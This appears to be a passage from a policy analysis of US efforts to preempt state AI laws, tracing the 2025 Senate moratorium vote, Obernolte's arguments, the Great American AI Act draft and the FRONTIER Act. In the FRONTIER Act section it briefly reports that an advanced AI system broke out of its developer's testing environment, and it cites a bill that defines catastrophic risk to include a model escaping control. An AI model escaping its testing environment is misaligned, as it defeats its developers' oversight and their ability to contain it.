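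The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the section, including the $500 million. The result came at 4:24 a.m., according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). Cruz voted for removal. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it and gave no reason during the debate. He voted against the whole budget bill later that day, so loyalty to the package doesn't explain his vote.

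The Senate passed the bill without the moratorium by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

### What the 99 votes show

The 99 votes for removal greatly overstate the opposition to preempting state AI laws. Before the vote, at least five Republicans had publicly opposed the moratorium or sponsored its removal: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Collins and Murkowski. Together with the 47 Democrats and independents, they had enough votes to remove it. The other 47 Republicans who voted for removal could not have saved the moratorium, and voting to keep it would only have put them on record against their own governors. Those 47 included Cruz, who had spent weeks trying to pass it.

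Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed easily is also doubtful. Even if Blackburn had stayed with him, the amendment to remove the section would have had 51 votes if Hawley, Paul, Collins and Murkowski had joined all the Democrats. An amendment fails on a tie, so Cruz would have needed to win over at least one of those four or a Democrat. This was possible, since Hawley had said a narrower text might be more acceptable, but nothing in the record shows that Cruz had the votes.

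Alvarez argued that the provision failed because of drafting flaws and procedural rules, and that the result did not mean almost every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. Her reading is more credible because her organization opposed the moratorium and could easily have presented the vote as a total rejection. The Byrd rule did lead Cruz to tie the moratorium to the broadband program, which brought new opponents and a confusing dispute over money.

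But procedure explains only part of the defeat. The parliamentarian had allowed the provision to go forward, and clearer drafting would not have satisfied Hawley, who wanted more regulation, or the governors, who wanted to keep their authority. Blackburn's objection was partly about timing. In a statement that Alvarez quotes, she said Congress could not block state laws until it passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy online.

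## Obernolte's case for federal rules before state rules

Obernolte, like Blackburn, wanted Congress to pass a national law on AI. "No one believes that AI should be unregulated," he told the House committee in May 2025, according to Hendrix. Unlike Blackburn, he wanted the states to stop regulating AI before Congress passed that law.

Obernolte made his argument piece by piece in public statements. He argued that AI is interstate commerce, so Congress should decide its main rules, and that fifty different sets of rules would hurt small companies most. He also expected states that had written their own rules to resist a federal law that replaced them. He concluded that the states should wait while Congress acts.

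### Interstate commerce

Few people dispute that Congress can regulate software that companies sell nationwide, but that does not settle which state laws Congress should displace. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment's historical review, starts from a common view in economics that each issue should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy.

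By that test, model development belongs mainly to Congress, since one model serves the whole country. Mortgage lending and self-driving cars are different, because states have long experience regulating both.

Most state AI laws concern particular uses. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, which found that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it, and sixteen set up bodies to study AI. Only Colorado imposed extensive duties on developers.

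Obernolte's point about interstate commerce is sound for only a few of the many state laws the moratorium covered. He later accepted that states should have "lanes" of their own.

### Small companies

IAPP reported that at a House hearing on 21 May 2025, the day before the House passed the budget bill, Obernolte said the moratorium was meant to help small companies succeed, not as a favor to Big Tech. In 2025, though, small firms faced few conflicting state laws. Virginia's governor had vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's law, Texas had narrowed its own bill before passing it, and Colorado had postponed most of its law to 30 June 2026.

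Obernolte could reply that Congress should act before the conflict arises. Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that it could arise, citing bills in New York, California and Nebraska that went beyond transparency. But the state bills with the clearest national effects covered the most advanced models and targeted major developers, so they posed the least risk to start-ups.

A single federal rule could also be more burdensome than the state rules it replaced. Critics have long accused the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both enforce national rules, of slowing innovation.

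At the same hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. His point is a good argument for a common law but a poor one for the moratorium, because the European Union wrote its own AI law.

### States' "creative ownership"

Obernolte argued that a federal AI law would be harder to pass if states spent several more years building their own rules. He blamed state legislatures for blocking a national privacy law the year before. "They feel a creative ownership over their frameworks," he said at the hearing, and he called this an "object lesson" in why Congress needed a moratorium. He expected states to defend their AI rules in the same way.

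Democrats on the subcommittee thought Obernolte had cause and effect backwards, since states had acted only when Congress failed to. Both accounts can be true, because Congress's inaction may lead states to write laws that may then make a federal bargain harder.

The history that Fu and Phillips-Robins review gives Obernolte partial support. They think the best time for Congress to preempt is after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are deeply entrenched. In their examples, though, state laws usually helped to bring about the federal law:

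- California set the first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider limits too, carmakers asked for national standards. Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but let California seek a waiver to keep its own.
- In the late 1980s many states considered food-labeling bills, and manufacturers lobbied for a national rule. Congress wrote a strict one and let the states enforce it but not change it.
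- Vermont required labels on genetically modified food in a 2014 law. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that displaced it.

California's waiver is a particular problem for Obernolte's argument, because Congress passed a national law and still let the state most committed to regulation keep its rules.

### Whether a pause would help Congress act

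Even if the states do obstruct a federal law, a moratorium might make one less likely. In the emissions and food-labeling cases, companies wanted a federal rule because they feared a growing number of state rules. The moratorium would have freed companies from most state AI rules, giving them much less reason to accept federal ones.

Critics also doubted that Congress would use the time well. Hendrix quoted a statement by Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, that lawmakers had "stalled on social media safeguards for a decade". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, predicted a decade without meaningful AI regulation.

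Obernolte answered that "Congress needs to get its act together", but the bill set Congress no deadline. A two-year pause would have kept more pressure on companies and lawmakers, because state enforcement would have been closer.

Congress has seldom preempted state laws without setting federal rules in their place. The closest exception that Fu and Phillips-Robins describe is airline deregulation. In 1978 Congress cut back its own economic rules for the industry and barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. But a federal aviation agency created twenty years earlier still regulated safety, whereas AI had no comparable federal regulator.

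The moratorium may also have had a constitutional problem. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't bar states from making laws in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. Defenders of the moratorium might have argued that it gave companies a federal right to operate free of state AI rules. Pairing preemption with federal rules would have avoided the dispute.

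### "A messaging amendment"

In February 2026, Obernolte gave a new account of the moratorium at a conference held by Incompas, a telecommunications trade group. Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* reported that he called it "very misunderstood" and said it had begun as "a messaging amendment" that he and his colleagues "never expected" to leave the Energy and Commerce Committee. He said he was shocked when it did, "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, and not at all surprised when the Senate removed it.

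Part of Obernolte's account is credible. He says he never saw the moratorium as a long-term solution, and in May 2025 he told the committee that he didn't want it to last ten years.

Obernolte's claim that he expected the moratorium to fail in committee is harder to believe. Guthrie, the committee's chairman, had put it in the text that his Republican majority was about to approve, and opponents needed a majority to take it out. Obernolte also came to the meeting with an argument designed for the Senate's Byrd rule, which he would not have needed if the moratorium were about to fail in committee. A week later he was still telling colleagues why Congress needed it.

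Nothing Obernolte said in public in May 2025 suggested that the moratorium was meant only to send a message. He may have had low expectations when he first helped draft the language and higher ones once Guthrie adopted it. He may also have fought for it while expecting it to fail.

Obernolte also said in February that the moratorium's supporters had never meant to deny the states a role. He said the federal government had to "go first and define where the lanes are", and the states could then innovate within them. This fits the law he wanted to pass next much better than the moratorium, which would have suspended most AI-specific state rules without specifying which ones the states could eventually enforce again.

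### Preemption and federal rules together

By February 2026, Obernolte had dropped the idea that states should stop regulating AI before Congress passed a federal framework. He told Nextgov/FCW that he hoped to avoid a moratorium and "go straight to passing that framework". He said preemption and federal regulation had to come in the same bill.

This was a large concession to his critics. If states keep their powers until Congress passes its own rules, companies that want relief from state laws have to support a federal law, and Congress can't suspend state protections and then do nothing. The concession also made his task harder, because an ordinary bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

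President Trump's December 2025 executive order also gave Obernolte a rough guide to which powers the states might keep. The order told officials to identify state AI laws that placed too heavy a burden on developers. It exempted some subjects from the preemption it called for, including child safety, data centers and state governments' own purchases of AI. Obernolte called this "very helpful" and hoped it would reassure people that there would be "state lanes for regulation". He expected any disagreement between the parties to be about which subjects to exempt.

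### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had also served on the task force. At the May 2025 hearing, Trahan had said that consumers wanted Congress to rein in technology companies, "not to give them blanket immunity". She wrote that she changed course after the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic AI model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

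On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Democrats (Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia) and two more Republicans (Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana) supported it. The draft covered the most advanced, or "frontier", models as well as the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

Its preemption clause was much narrower than the moratorium. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the clause would have lasted three years and applied to state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that it could preempt several state laws, including three on frontier developers.

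The draft still met opposition. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Ten days after the release, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed opponents in industry, civil society and labor, but called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

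Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had opposed the 2025 moratorium, warned that the draft threatened state laws protecting artists, civil rights and children online, according to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. The warning was probably too broad. A law against discriminatory hiring software mostly regulates how employers use AI, so a clause limited to model development should not affect it. A state rule telling developers to train their models not to produce sexual images of children would have been more likely to be preempted, because it protects children by regulating development.

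The time limit was a drawback for companies, which would have had to prepare for federal duties while knowing that state laws might return after three years. Trahan told reporters on 9 June that she would not have begun the project unless she believed "that something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

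### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft, the same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). That week an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Houchin cited the incident as the kind that companies should have to disclose, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

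The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements grow with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer has to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks when it releases the model, and has to report critical safety incidents to the government.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly outside audit.
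- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

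Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments' use of AI. The provisions on minors and government purchasing match two of the exemptions in Trump's order.

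In those three areas, the bill would bar states from setting stricter rules, but states could still help enforce the bill. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The task force had described a similar arrangement in the children's privacy law COPPA.

The sponsors' explanation, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws they wanted to displace. The bill's text is less clear because it doesn't define "new". If the word refers to obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, those three laws would survive. A court would probably give weight to the sponsors' stated aim, but the sponsors could have removed the doubt by deleting "new".

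There are also two gaps between the preemption and the federal rules. Section 9 has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and begin audits. For part of that year, a company might have no enforceable duty under state or federal law to publish a safety framework. The second gap is that the ban on state incident reporting applies to AI models of any size, while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. A state could not write a special rule requiring the developer of a smaller model to report a stolen model or a failed safeguard, even though the bill would not require that report.

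The table compares the three proposals.

| | State laws affected | Duration | Federal rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most laws aimed at AI or automated decisions | Ten years | None |
| June 2026 draft | Laws specifically on AI model development | Three years | Frontier model rules, with measures on workforce, cybersecurity and research |
| H.R. 9925 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | No end date | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders |

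H.R. 9925 overrides the fewest state laws, but it does so permanently. The bill is easier to defend than a long moratorium because it would replace the state rules with a permanent federal standard. It is also harder to revisit, because the states would not automatically regain their powers if the federal rules proved weak.

Some groups that had doubts about the draft preferred the new bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

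The federal duties in H.R. 9925 apply mainly to a handful of very large developers, as do the state laws that the sponsors wanted to replace. Obernolte's earlier argument about small companies therefore has little relevance to this bill. The case for it depends on whether one national regulator would oversee those large developers better than several states would.

Events in 2026 also count against his claim that state laws would keep Congress from acting. When he and Trahan introduced the bill, three states had already passed frontier AI laws and Congress had imposed no moratorium. Those laws may have given companies a reason to negotiate, though Trahan attributed her own decision to Mythos.

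### Trahan's revision

House leaders sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Committee approval might not have helped much, since none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor when Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) came out in September.

Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act that sets minimum federal rules without preempting stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026). Her revision keeps the independent verification organizations and the government's power to block dangerous models.

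Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues don't give his reason, but the loss of preemption is the obvious candidate, since he had sought a single national standard from the start. Two other serious frontier AI bills before Congress also leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

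Neither version of the FRONTIER Act has become law. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, when Democrats take control. Obernolte would then have to seek preemption from a majority whose members mostly opposed it in 2025.
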